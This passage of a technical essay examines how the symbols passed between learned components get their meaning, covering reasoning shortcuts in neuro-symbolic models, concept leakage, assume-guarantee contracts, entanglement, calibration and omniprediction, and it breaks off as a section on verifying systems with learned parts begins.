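This part of the dispute is about human readers, and model size affects a downstream program differently. The irrigation controller needs the correct meaning of one node, whether the weather model has two nodes or two billion. The number of symbols someone must ground depends on how many cross the interface, and the size of the rest of the model mainly affects how much computation it takes to answer queries.

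### Two formal accounts

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, formalize a distinction like Tan's using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. They describe a model as having a structure, which is a diagram of boxes connected by wires, and an implementation, which assigns a function or probability table to each box. Neural networks and causal models can both be drawn this way, so having a diagram doesn't make a model interpretable.

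An interpretation has two parts. The abstract interpretation assigns meanings to the wires and boxes. For example, wire V might stand for brightness. The concrete interpretation assigns meanings to particular values, so that V = 0 is dark and V = 1 is bright. The irrigation controller that treated rainy days as dry ones had the correct abstract interpretation, that A was about rain, but the wrong concrete one. Both parts may be incomplete. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, the inputs and outputs have meanings, but the internal components usually have none known in advance.

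Tull and colleagues use the word "framework" for the set of meaningful calculations that a model's structure supports. As a statistical model, the rain model gives a 66% chance of rain on a day when the pavement is wet. As a causal model, it can also give the chance of rain after someone has wet the pavement with a hose, which remains 30% because hosing a pavement doesn't affect the weather. The labels and the three probabilities are the same in both cases, but a program that has no record of which framework applies may give the wrong answer for the hose case.

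These interpretations map into what Tull and colleagues call "human-friendly" terms. Their definitions would work equally well with terms meant for a program, such as a field name, a unit and a permitted range. Tull and colleagues call models "compositionally-interpretable" when they have many interpreted parts that can combine in different ways, including causal models with meaningful variables. They leave open how to learn such models from data.

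Nothing so far forces a label to be right. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add a consistency condition. Let F take each part of the diagram to the function it implements. Let I_S give a part's meaning according to its place in the structure, and let I_C give a function's meaning according to its behaviour. The condition is

I_S = I_C ∘ F

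which means that labelling a part from the diagram must give the same result as examining what the part computes and labelling that. Suppose a box in a driving system has the name "pedestrian", but tests show that its output is high for red lights. The two routes then give different answers, and the interpretation fails. Gauderis and colleagues argue that a label based on structure alone may not match what a component does. A label based on behaviour alone has the opposite defect, since it may give the same explanation to two components that work differently inside.

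The condition detects a conflict between two labellings, but someone still has to supply I_C, which connects the symbols to the world. Read strictly, the condition is also a problem for models without sensory inputs. If a diagram contains one node for rain and another for power cuts, each with probability 0.3, then F assigns the same distribution to both, and I_C has to give them the same meaning. The condition suits perception networks better, because two detectors with different meanings respond to different pictures.

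Gauderis and colleagues also judge explanations by how many bits they require, counting two terms: the length of a description of the model's parts and wiring, and the further bits needed to relate the parts to human concepts. Rewriting the model in a more compact form improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in the first term as it adds to the second. For instance, a rewrite that saves 300 bits of description and adds 200 bits of interpretation reduces the total by 100 bits, but if it adds 400 bits of interpretation, the explanation gets worse.

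In general, compression doesn't guarantee readability. Gauderis and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming a coding scheme that gives shorter codes to forms that are easier to interpret, which makes shorter descriptions easier to interpret more or less by construction. They expect the scheme to fit real models because they conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system, though they state that their theorems don't depend on this conjecture. The theorems leave open the empirical question of whether short descriptions of real networks use concepts that people, or other programs, already have.

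### Right answers from the wrong symbols

The clearest evidence about mislabelled symbols comes from neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network supplies the symbols for a set of logical rules. Researchers call these symbols concepts (such as "red light" or "pedestrian") and the rules' conclusion a label (such as "stop"). Engineers usually train the system on pictures paired with the correct label, because few datasets record the correct concepts. The rules contain the word "pedestrian", and engineers hope training will make the network use it for pedestrians.

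In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed reasoning shortcuts, which are ways of assigning concepts that fit the training labels as well as possible but don't match the true concepts. Further training on the same labels won't remove a shortcut, because the fit can't improve. Accuracy on similar test pictures won't reveal it either.

Their example is a car with the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". The network can report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, and the car still stops every time it should. Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, a pedestrian steps out while the light is green. The network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance doesn't stop.

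Marconato and colleagues also showed how to count the possible shortcuts. Suppose the network's concepts depend only on the true ones. Let α be the translation from true concepts g to reported concepts, and let β be the rule that turns concepts into a label. A translation fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training set

The driving rule has few enough possible translations to count by hand. Two yes-or-no concepts give four situations: nothing ahead, a red light, a pedestrian, or both. The network could output any of the four combinations in each situation, which gives 4⁴ = 256 translations. When nothing is ahead, the network has to output no hazards, or the car will stop without cause. In each of the other three situations, any output with at least one hazard correctly stops the car, so there are three choices each time. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 translations,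 of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

The rule and the labelled actions eliminated 229 of the 256 candidates without anyone naming a concept in any picture. This bears on Wentworth's argument because it shows that structure helps ground symbols when it is attached to outputs whose meaning is known. Here it was not enough, since 27 candidates remained.

Adding rules can eliminate more translations. If engineers also train the network on emergencies, where the ambulance must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian, the report has to be right about pedestrians in all four situations. Only 4 of the 27 translations remain. One is correct, and the other three still make mistakes about red lights when a pedestrian is present, because those mistakes don't change the action under either rule. For any set of rules, training on several tasks at once, called multi-task learning, leaves only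 the translations that fit every rule.

The network's design also affects which translations fit the data. Suppose one detector can respond only to pedestrians and the other only to red lights. If the training data include all four situations, only the correct translation fits. But if pedestrians appear only at red lights, a pedestrian detector that never fires fits just as well, since the red light already explains every stop.

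### How often it happens

Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic methods on tasks that use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one task, the system sees two digits and learns from their sum. If it learns only that the two digits add up to 5, it could read a 2 and a 3 as a 1 and a 4. A misreading that still gives the right answer is called a shortcut. For each method, the researchers trained models on data that covered every pair of digits until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these models had learned a shortcut. When the researchers made each model process the two digits separately, none did.

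This remedy stopped working when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. One method, which adds a penalty during training when outputs break the rules, had an F1 score of 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. The F1 score combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect model scores 100. A program could have relied on this model for the sums, but almost all the digits it received would have been wrong.

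The real driving data came from BDD-OIA, a set of pictures taken from car dashboards. Each picture has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions, and the rules forbid combinations such as moving forward while stopping. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog, a method that gives zero probability to any action that conflicts with the rules and the reported concepts. When trained only on the actions, it scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. For some actions, it reported the same combination of concepts regardless of what was in the scene. Every action still followed the rules given the reported concepts, so a compliance check would have found no violations.

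Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) were the first to test the ambulance thought experiment, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Their benchmark, rsbench, includes computer-generated traffic scenes whose contents the researchers control. They trained five kinds of model on the ordinary traffic rules, then tested them under rules that allow a vehicle to cross red lights in an emergency. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

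| Model | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The first two rows are the fairest test of reuse because DeepProbLog (probabilistic logic) and Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy logic) both apply written rules to named concepts, so an engineer can change the rules and keep the network. Both performed worse when the rules were changed, DeepProbLog by 18 points.

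The other three have no written rules to replace, which makes their results harder to compare. The plain network had the best score for actions before the change and lost 46 points. The network built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, lost only 9, although its measured concepts were the worst. Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract concepts from these two networks after training, and they warn that the extraction method can add noise. So the table is good evidence that systems with poor concepts can fail under new rules, but it doesn't show that a concept score predicts the size of the failure.

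### Remedies and their costs

The most dependable remedy is to train the network with concept labels. On the real driving pictures, these labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. They didn't help with left turns, because many of the human annotations for the relevant concepts were wrong. For the runway network, a simulator can supply the true position with every training picture with almost no extra effort, but for a dataset of real streets, people have to mark each pedestrian and traffic light.

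Remedies that take less work depend heavily on the task. In the multi-task experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained models to predict both the sum and the product of two digits. A sum of 5 doesn't distinguish 2 and 3 from 1 and 4, but their products, 6 and 4, do. Training on sums alone gave concept scores of about zero, and training on both gave scores above 98 for all three methods. But this remedy requires a second task that uses the same concepts, and it is less obvious what that would be for driving.

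Two other remedies change the training objective. A reconstruction penalty makes the network keep enough information to reconstruct its input, which discourages it from using one concept for two different-looking things. An entropy penalty pushes the network to use all its concepts about equally often. On the restricted digit pairs, neither remedy alone fixed any of the three methods. When the researchers combined both with partial concept labels, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 0.1 to 96.2, but the method that penalizes broken rules reached only 47.2.

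Engineers can also look for shortcuts before training. The countrss tool in rsbench expresses the problem as a logical formula and uses a solver to count the solutions. For three yes-or-no concepts whose label is true when all three are true, it finds 6 solutions if the training data are complete. These appear to include the correct one, since three concepts can be rearranged in 3! = 6 ways. If the label instead depends on whether an odd number of concepts are true, it finds 24, because the network can also invert any two concepts without changing the label. With only one training example, this count rises to 192. The method assumes that each picture determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label, which is true of every rsbench task except BDD-OIA, the one with real driving pictures.

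Later work has done more to explain what causes shortcuts than to make them less of a problem. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its example, a system has to match four network outputs to four digits using facts about sums. Swapping the digits 1 and 2 leaves every fact true, so no number of examples of the same kind will distinguish 1 from 2. The driving rule has the same symmetry, since "pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian".

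*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each network output to exactly one logical symbol, whereas earlier methods pass probability distributions to the logic. It reports significantly fewer shortcuts on variants of the handwritten-digit tasks. However, a one-to-one connection doesn't determine which output goes with which symbol, since the exchange of 1 and 2 in the other paper is also one-to-one.

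*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025; revised August 2026) reviews the field and still lists effective remedies that don't require extensive annotation as an open problem. It argues that a different neuro-symbolic architecture won't by itself prevent shortcuts. It also explains why engineers overlook the problem. In an ordinary logic program, the programmer picks a name and writes every rule to fit it, so the name and meaning agree from the start. But in a system that learns to add two digits, the programmer may define ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right, and the model may learn to use each set for the other digit.

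An error in what a symbol means carries over to other tools that use the symbol. If an engineer uses a verifier to prove that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian, the verifier can only check what happens when the symbol "pedestrian" is true. For the network that reports pedestrians as red lights, the proof may succeed without protecting anyone on the road.

### Concept leakage

A symbol can also be correct and carry more information than its name suggests. This happens in concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then compute the final output from those predictions alone. They are designed so that a person or program can read and correct the concepts. Leakage occurs when the numerical scores for the concepts carry extra information that the final layer uses.

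The runway system can show how. Suppose the only concept is "the aircraft is on the positive side of the centre line", with a score s between 0 and 1, and engineers train the concept and the steering together. The network might learn to output

s = 0.5 + 0.1p

for positions p up to five metres from the line. A score above 0.5 always means the positive side, so the concept is right in every case. But the score also encodes the distance. With a heading error of zero, the final layer can recover the original steering command exactly by using φ = −7.4(s − 0.5). At p = 2, the score is 0.7 and φ is −1.48, as before.

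It would be wrong for a monitoring program to treat a score of 0.7 as "70% likely to be on the positive side", because the side isn't in doubt. The problem is more serious when an operator confirms the side by setting the score to 1. The final layer then responds as if the aircraft were five metres off the line and outputs −3.7, which makes the steering worse even though the operator was right about the side.

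Engineers can prevent this leak by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. The steering then depends only on the side, so the aircraft gets the same command at 20 centimetres as at four metres. This makes the steering less accurate, which shows that the list of concepts was incomplete. Adding the distance as a second named output would fix this case, but nobody knows how to write a complete list of concepts for a photograph of a street.

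Giving a concept bottleneck model some labelled examples doesn't ensure that its concepts are accurate. Bortolotti and colleagues trained one on traffic scenes with about 700 labelled examples covering nine important concepts, including pedestrians and red lights. Of the five models, it had the highest concept score, 0.61, but the lowest action score under the ordinary rules. They attribute the low action score to the final layer being too simple to compute the actions from the concepts. A more flexible final layer might raise the action score, but it would also be better able to exploit any information that leaks through the concept predictions.

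### Planning problems that parse but are wrong

The grounding problem also arises when a language model writes the symbols itself. A conventional planner needs a file that lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal, usually in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The Planetarium benchmark tests whether language models can write these files from plain English descriptions. Far more of the resulting files parse than describe the problem correctly.

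Suppose the request is to put block a on block b, and the model writes the goal as on(b, a). The file contains no syntax error, both blocks exist, and the planner finds a valid plan. The robot then puts b on a. The parser and the planner could not have caught the mistake, because neither received the English request.

Comparing the file word by word with a reference answer isn't enough to check for this kind of error, because two correct files may list the facts in a different order or use different names for the blocks. If one file consistently uses x and y where the other uses a and b, both describe the same planning problem, for the reason Wentworth gave about causal diagrams. A checker can therefore ignore the names and compare the pattern of relations, which will expose a reversed goal if the starting facts distinguish the two blocks. The robot still needs the names, since it has to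 use its camera to determine which block on the table is a.

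## Joining a learned model to other components

Even when a module's outputs are labelled correctly, other components can come to depend on an undocumented property of those outputs. Suppose a car's distance sensor always reads 2 metres short, so an engineer makes the braking controller add 2 metres to every reading. With a truck 20 metres ahead, the sensor outputs 18 and the controller correctly computes 20. Then the supplier delivers a better sensor, whose readings are always within 0.5 metres of the true distance. The unchanged controller still adds 2 metres, so it places the truck 21.5 to 22.5 metres away, and the car brakes late.

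Suppose a controller relies on a sensor's error being the same on every reading, however large that error is. Replacing the sensor with one whose error varies can break the controller, even if the new sensor's worst error is a quarter of the old one's constant error. To build on a module's output, the designer of another component has to know what each value means, what kind of error to expect and whether a stated probability is reliable. All of this must stay true after someone retrains or replaces the module.

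### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers who build systems from separately designed parts record these facts in contracts. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, developed the mathematics for a project in which distributed teams worked on one system at the same time. In the usual form, a contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A describes the inputs and surroundings in which the component will work, and the guarantee G describes what the component will then do. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, gives the test for a single run τ of the system:

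τ satisfies (A, G) if and only if τ satisfies A ⇒ G

The arrow means "if A holds, then G holds".

On the runway, the network's contract might assume daylight and a dry surface, and guarantee a position estimate within 0.5 metres of the truth. The controller's contract might assume an estimate within 0.5 metres, and guarantee that the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Because the network guarantees what the controller assumes, the two together guarantee that the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the centre line in daylight on a dry runway. Neither team has to study the other's component. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for calculating with contracts, describes their purpose as independent and concurrent design.

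Contracts also give a rule for replacing components. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) calls a component more capable if it requires less of its surroundings or guarantees more. A more capable component can replace the old one without anyone rechecking the rest of the system, if the rest relies only on the contract.

The braking controller broke that condition. If the old sensor's contract guaranteed a reading within 2 metres of the true distance, the new sensor satisfies it. But under that contract a reading of 18 could mean any distance from 16 to 20 metres, so nobody checking the controller against it would have approved adding 2 metres to the reading. If the contract instead guaranteed a reading exactly 2 metres short, the controller was correct and the new sensor violates the contract. Checking against either contract would have exposed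 the problem before the car left the workshop, but an accuracy score could not, because it doesn't record which property the controller uses.

### Why a learned model's contract is usually statistical

Engineers have no formula that links pictures to positions, so they can rarely derive a perception network's guarantee from its inputs. They usually test the network on a sample of pictures and report a rate, such as "within 0.5 metres on 99% of pictures". The rate holds for pictures drawn the same way as the sample, so the input distribution is part of the assumption.

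If 99% of the estimates are good and the controller reads ten a second, it will receive a bad one every ten seconds on average. Consecutive pictures look alike, so the bad estimates may arrive in runs. A long run is much more dangerous to a moving aircraft than the same number of isolated errors, but the rate is the same in both cases.

The controller also affects which pictures the camera takes. If the test pictures come from runs that stayed close to the centre line, few show the runway from six metres off that line. With a new controller that strays further, the network will receive pictures from outside its tested range. Replacing the controller can therefore invalidate the network's contract even if the network itself is unchanged.

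*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires engineers to retain the assumptions about input distributions when they combine probabilistic guarantees. Suppose two modules in a chain each meet their guarantee on 99% of inputs. Both will meet it on at least 98%, but only if engineers measured the second module on inputs like those the first one produces. If they tested it on perfect inputs, as often happens when teams work separately, the 99% figure is little evidence of how it will perform in the chain.

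The contract is an implication, so a run in which the assumption fails satisfies it no matter what the component does. *ScenicProver* measures the probability that a run satisfies the contract, which can therefore be high even for a bad component. For example, if the contract assumes a dry, sunlit runway, this assumption holds in 10% of runs, and the network breaks its guarantee in half of those, the contract still holds in 95% of all runs. A consumer also needs the failure rate among runs in which the assumption holds, which here is 50%.

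*CUBICS* (2026) gives a safety-relevant learned component a separate guarantee for each situation it may meet and measures how well the evidence supports each guarantee. In principle, one component's guarantees can serve as evidence for the next one's assumptions, but the paper tests only single components and leaves combinations to future work. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled machines, suggests that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it.

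### Entanglement

Systems with several learned parts normally depend on unstated properties. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input to a trained model changes, the best weights for all the other inputs may change too. Their paper also describes the sensor problem in general form. A model trained on a miscalibrated signal has probably adapted to the error, so silently correcting the signal will disrupt the model.

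Averaging several models can create the same dependence. Suppose one model overestimates a distance by 1 metre, another underestimates it by 1 metre, and the system uses their mean, which is correct. If engineers then fix the first model's error, the mean will be half a metre too low.

Sculley and colleagues describe a problem called correction cascades. A team has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem, so it trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Another team then trains a third model to correct the second one's output. Eventually, improving any single model makes the whole system worse, because each later model was fitted to the errors of the one before it.

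Repairing this requires knowing who uses each output, and often nobody knows. One team may log a model's predictions, and another may start reading the log without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call such readers undeclared consumers. In the car, a parking assistant might apply its own correction to the same distance readings, and the engineers who updated the braking controller for the new sensor would have no reason to look there. Access restrictions prevent undeclared use. A frozen copy of the old model lets consumers move to the new version when they are ready, but it means maintaining several versions and using stale ones. Sculley and colleagues base their account on experience with live systems, so it explains how these failures arise but gives little idea of how common they are.

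### What repairing one part achieves

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect of repairs to a system's components before anyone had built them. The system was the image captioner from the blender example, a 2015 system with a detector, a language model and a ranker. Paid crowdworkers corrected the output of one component, the researchers fed the corrected output back into the running system, and crowdworkers also judged whether the captions had improved. To make corrections, workers could add or remove detected objects and activities, remove captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and choose a better caption from the ranker's top ten. The test used 1,000 photographs.

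| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The ranker was the best component to improve, although the system's designers had expected it to be the detector. Repairing the ranker could yield a satisfactory caption for at most 80.8% of the photographs, because the rest had none in the top ten.

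The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything, so the averages show little sign of entanglement. Entanglement does appear in particular images and kinds of repair. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model gave a bear in glasses too low a probability and produced a caption about a person. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists left 57.1% of captions satisfactory, slightly fewer than with no repair. The gap of seven photographs in 1,000 could be chance, but the correction clearly did not produce the expected gain. Nushi and colleagues attribute this to the language model's inability to use the corrected words.

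The method requires workers to correct or choose between the outputs that components pass to each other. A worker can do this with words or sentences, but could not correct a latent vector. Nushi and colleagues therefore limit the method to systems whose components exchange data that people can interpret.

### Better parts, worse systems

Retraining the downstream component would fix the braking controller, since a controller fitted to the new sensor would stop adding 2 metres. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, asked whether retraining is always enough. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes an upstream model v better by its own test, yet leaves a downstream model w worse even after w has been retrained on the new outputs. With ℓ for the error on a fixed test and a prime for the new version,

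ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v), but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w)

To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's error into three terms:

- **Upstream error** remains even if the downstream model makes the best possible use of what it receives. It rises when the upstream model discards something useful. A model that gets better at separating cats from dogs may start giving all dogs nearly the same code, which ruins it for a consumer that identifies breeds.
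- **Approximation error** arises because the downstream model's form can't express that best use. More accurate upstream points may lie along a curve that a straight-line classifier can't follow.
- **Estimation error** arises because the downstream model learns from limited data, and the new outputs may require a more complicated rule than its examples can support.

The experiment used a system like those in self-driving cars and tested it on KITTI, a collection of road scenes. One network compares images from two cameras and estimates disparity, the distance each point shifts between them. A fixed formula, depth = C / disparity, converts the disparities into a map of points in space, and two more networks find cars and pedestrians in that map. The baseline disparity network was trained to minimise errors in depth. Training a new one to minimise errors in disparity instead reduced the average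 disparity error on the test from 1.28 to 1.21.

The researchers retrained the car detectors on the new estimates, and both got worse. Average precision, a score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for one design and from 33.64 to 32.78 for the other. They got worse because distance equals C divided by disparity, so the same error in disparity causes a larger error in distance for far points. If C is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and an estimate of 39 puts it at 10.3 metres. A point 50 metres away has a disparity of 8, and an estimate of 7 puts it at 57 metres. The disparity test counts these errors equally, so the new network could improve on near points while getting worse on far ones, and most cars in the data were far away.

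Wu and colleagues more or less agree that the new network was no better in any way that matters for detecting cars, and they attribute the fall in car detection to upstream error. The pedestrian result is harder to explain this way. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better, yet one pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. That detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new estimates raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20, so the estimates had contained better information that the detector had at first failed to use.

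The drops for cars were only about one point, and this is one system on one dataset, so the result shows that self-defeating improvements can happen in a realistic design, but not how often they do. A contract that bounded the error in metres for each range of distances would have revealed the car problem before anyone retrained a detector, but not the pedestrian problem, which came from how the consumer had been trained.

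### Probabilities that a consumer can act on

Wu and colleagues suggest tightening a model's interface by calibrating its outputs. A model f is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability p:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

A calibrated probability keeps its meaning after retraining if engineers recalibrate each new version of the model. Components with different goals can also use the same probability. For example, an irrigation controller can use the probability of rain, p, to decide whether to water. In a vegetable garden, watering before rain wastes water, a loss of 1, and skipping a dry day causes a loss of 4. Skipping has the lower expected loss when 4(1 − p) < p, so the controller should skip watering when p is above 0.8. For a bed of cacti, where the losses are reversed, it should skip when p is above 0.2. The same forecast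 works for both gardens, and the forecasting model needs no information about either one.

A miscalibrated forecast can make the vegetable garden's controller choose the wrong action and misjudge its cost. Suppose it rains on only 60% of the days with a forecast of 90%. The controller skips watering and expects an average cost of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per day. The real average is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is more than the 0.6 that watering would have cost.

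Calibration alone guarantees little. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. A forecast of 50% may also be calibrated over the whole year when the chance of rain is 20% in summer and 80% in winter, which misleads anyone who uses it only in summer. Multicalibration, which began in research on fairness, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. Even multicalibration doesn't determine how to combine two modules' outputs. If two calibrated detectors each output 0.7, the probability that both events happen can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how the events are related.

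Forecasts over many categories are harder to calibrate. Strict calibration requires that, among all cases with the same list of predicted probabilities, the real frequencies match the list. Nobody can collect enough cases for every possible list, because with probabilities rounded to tenths there are 8,008 lists for seven categories and more than 10²³ for 1,000 categories.

#### Decision calibration

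Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, observed that a consumer with a few available actions doesn't need all those lists to be right. A hospital that either treats a patient or doesn't only needs the errors to average out within the group it treats and the group it doesn't. A predictor p̂ is decision calibrated if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

Here ℓ is the consumer's loss function, which measures how bad each action is under each outcome, and δ is a rule that turns predictions into actions. The left side uses outcomes Ŷ drawn from the predicted probabilities, so the consumer can calculate it in advance. The right side uses the real outcomes Y. The two sides must match for every loss function over at most K actions, paired with every rule that is optimal for some such loss.

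The consumer gets two guarantees. First, choosing the action with the lowest predicted loss will, on average, be no worse than following the rule suited to any other loss function in the set. Second, the predicted loss will equal the real loss, which matters to a hospital that may never learn what happened to many of its patients.

The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues searches for the division of predictions into K groups with the largest average errors, shifts each group's predictions by its average error, and repeats. The number of cases required grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and categories. They tested it on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. Before recalibration, a hospital choosing whether to treat would generally have suffered a much higher loss than the predictions implied, but afterwards the actual and predicted losses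 nearly matched. The method also reduced this gap over 500 random loss functions with three actions, and accuracy rose by 0.4%. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, it still helped with 1,000 categories, but less.

Both guarantees concern averages over the whole population, so the loss for one group of patients can still be far from the prediction. There are also computational problems. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, although the number of cases needed stays manageable. Zhao and colleagues had used an approximate search. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) notes that risk-averse consumers often have non-linear losses, for which the original approach can require exponentially large representations, and looks for ways to avoid this.

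#### Omnipredictors

A forecast of 30% every day also satisfies decision calibration, because the definition compares ways of using one set of predictions. It doesn't test whether better predictions were possible. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) proposed a guarantee that does.

The usual approach is to train a model for one loss function, which can destroy what another consumer needs. A rain model trained to minimise absolute error should output 1 whenever rain is more likely than not. It gives the same output for a 60% chance and a 95% chance, so the vegetable garden, which has to act at 80%, can't recover the difference. An omnipredictor p avoids this for a whole set L of loss functions. For every ℓ in L,

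E[ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ min E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

where the minimum runs over a reference class H of models and k_ℓ is a simple function that turns a prediction into the best action for ℓ. A consumer who picks a loss function years later, with no access to the training data, will do almost as well as if someone had trained the best model in H for that purpose.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that a predictor multicalibrated for a class of models H is an omnipredictor for all convex loss functions that meet mild smoothness conditions. This means that, for any such loss, its predictions can be converted into decisions that do about as well as the best model in H. They also showed that this can fail for non-convex losses. Because the guarantee is relative to H, if no model in H predicts rain well, an omnipredictor may not either.

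Theoretical work has greatly reduced the number of training examples that omniprediction needs. According to Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, the number for a 2023 method grew as 1/ε¹⁰, which is ten billion at ε = 0.1, ignoring other factors. They reduced the growth to close to 1/ε², or 100 at the same ε, by showing that a condition weaker than full calibration is enough. This is about as many examples as training for a single loss function takes. Their predictors were randomised, however, so the same input could get different predictions on different occasions. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, note that this complicates auditing and downstream decisions, and they removed the randomness using essentially the same number of examples. Full multicalibration still needs more, at about 1/ε³.

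Multicalibration is also used in production. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that Meta uses it on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions per second. They attribute its slow adoption to methods that required engineers to define every group by hand, scaled badly and sometimes made predictions worse. Their method needs only a list of features and finds the miscalibrated regions automatically. In live comparisons it beat Platt scaling, a standard method that fits one curve to a model's scores, on 24 of 27 models. These are a company's figures for its own tool, and they measure prediction quality, not whether new consumers could use the models for unplanned purposes.

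### The case for training everything together

This effort seems unnecessary if one training process can adjust every part at once. A jointly trained braking system would learn to correct for the missing 2 metres without anyone noticing them. The disparity network would receive the car detector's errors as part of its own training signal and learn to estimate distant points more accurately. A contract restricts the parts to exchanging information in terms that engineers chose in advance, which may leave out something useful.

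Joint training can improve performance on a fixed task, and a team that owns every component and never reuses any of them may reasonably choose it. Wu and colleagues accept that it can resolve some self-defeating improvements, but they list reasons why it is often impossible. A cloud provider may own one of the models, the training data may sit in different data centres, some models can't pass a training signal backwards, and one model may have thousands of consumers with conflicting demands.

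Even where joint training is possible, it makes the system harder to test and change later. In the runway system that maps pictures directly to rudder commands, a tester can't trace a failure to one part, and any change of sensor means retraining and retesting everything. With contracts, ten perception modules and ten controllers need 20 separate checks instead of tests of all 100 pairs. The merged system also still takes pictures from a camera and sends commands to a rudder, so somebody still has to state what it assumes about the pictures and guarantees about the commands.

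Joint training can also preserve an interface. In *Neural Network Gradient-Based Learning of Black-Box Function Interfaces*, Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues (2019) trained a network to call an existing program, such as one that adds numbers, without examples of the correct calls. Because a training signal can't pass through the program, they trained a second network to imitate it, used the imitation while training the first network, and then replaced it with the real program. The first network had to learn to produce outputs that the real program could accept.

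In one task, the system answered questions such as whether 7.5 is greater than 8.2. With 250 training examples, it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the same architecture trained end to end without the program. With 10,000 examples, the figures were 100% and 98%. In another task, the system learned to add handwritten digits from their totals alone. Its first network reached 98.6% accuracy on single digits without being given digit labels. After training on sequences of ten digits, the system had an average error of 3.3 on sequences of 100, compared with 7.88 for an end-to-end network. A third task replaced addition with a lookup table to test whether engineers could later change the table without retraining.

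These are small tasks in which the program is exactly right and its inputs have an obvious meaning. The digit network also processed each picture separately, a restriction that also removed the shortcuts in Marconato and colleagues' experiments. Engineers joining a perception network to a controller would first have to choose which quantities pass between them, and joint training can't choose quantities to suit components that will use them but don't exist yet.

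## Proving that a system with a learned component is safe

Engineers may try to prove a system safe long after they have trained its networks, so the verifier is often a component added later. Verification requires more of a network than control does. Engineers must be able to state the specification in terms of the network's outputs. The verifier must be able to analyse the network's structure, unless the proof can avoid doing so. The network's error must also have a bound that holds for every input the system may meet, because a network with a low average error on test images can still make an error on a single image that sends an aircraft off the runway.

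### From pixels to metres

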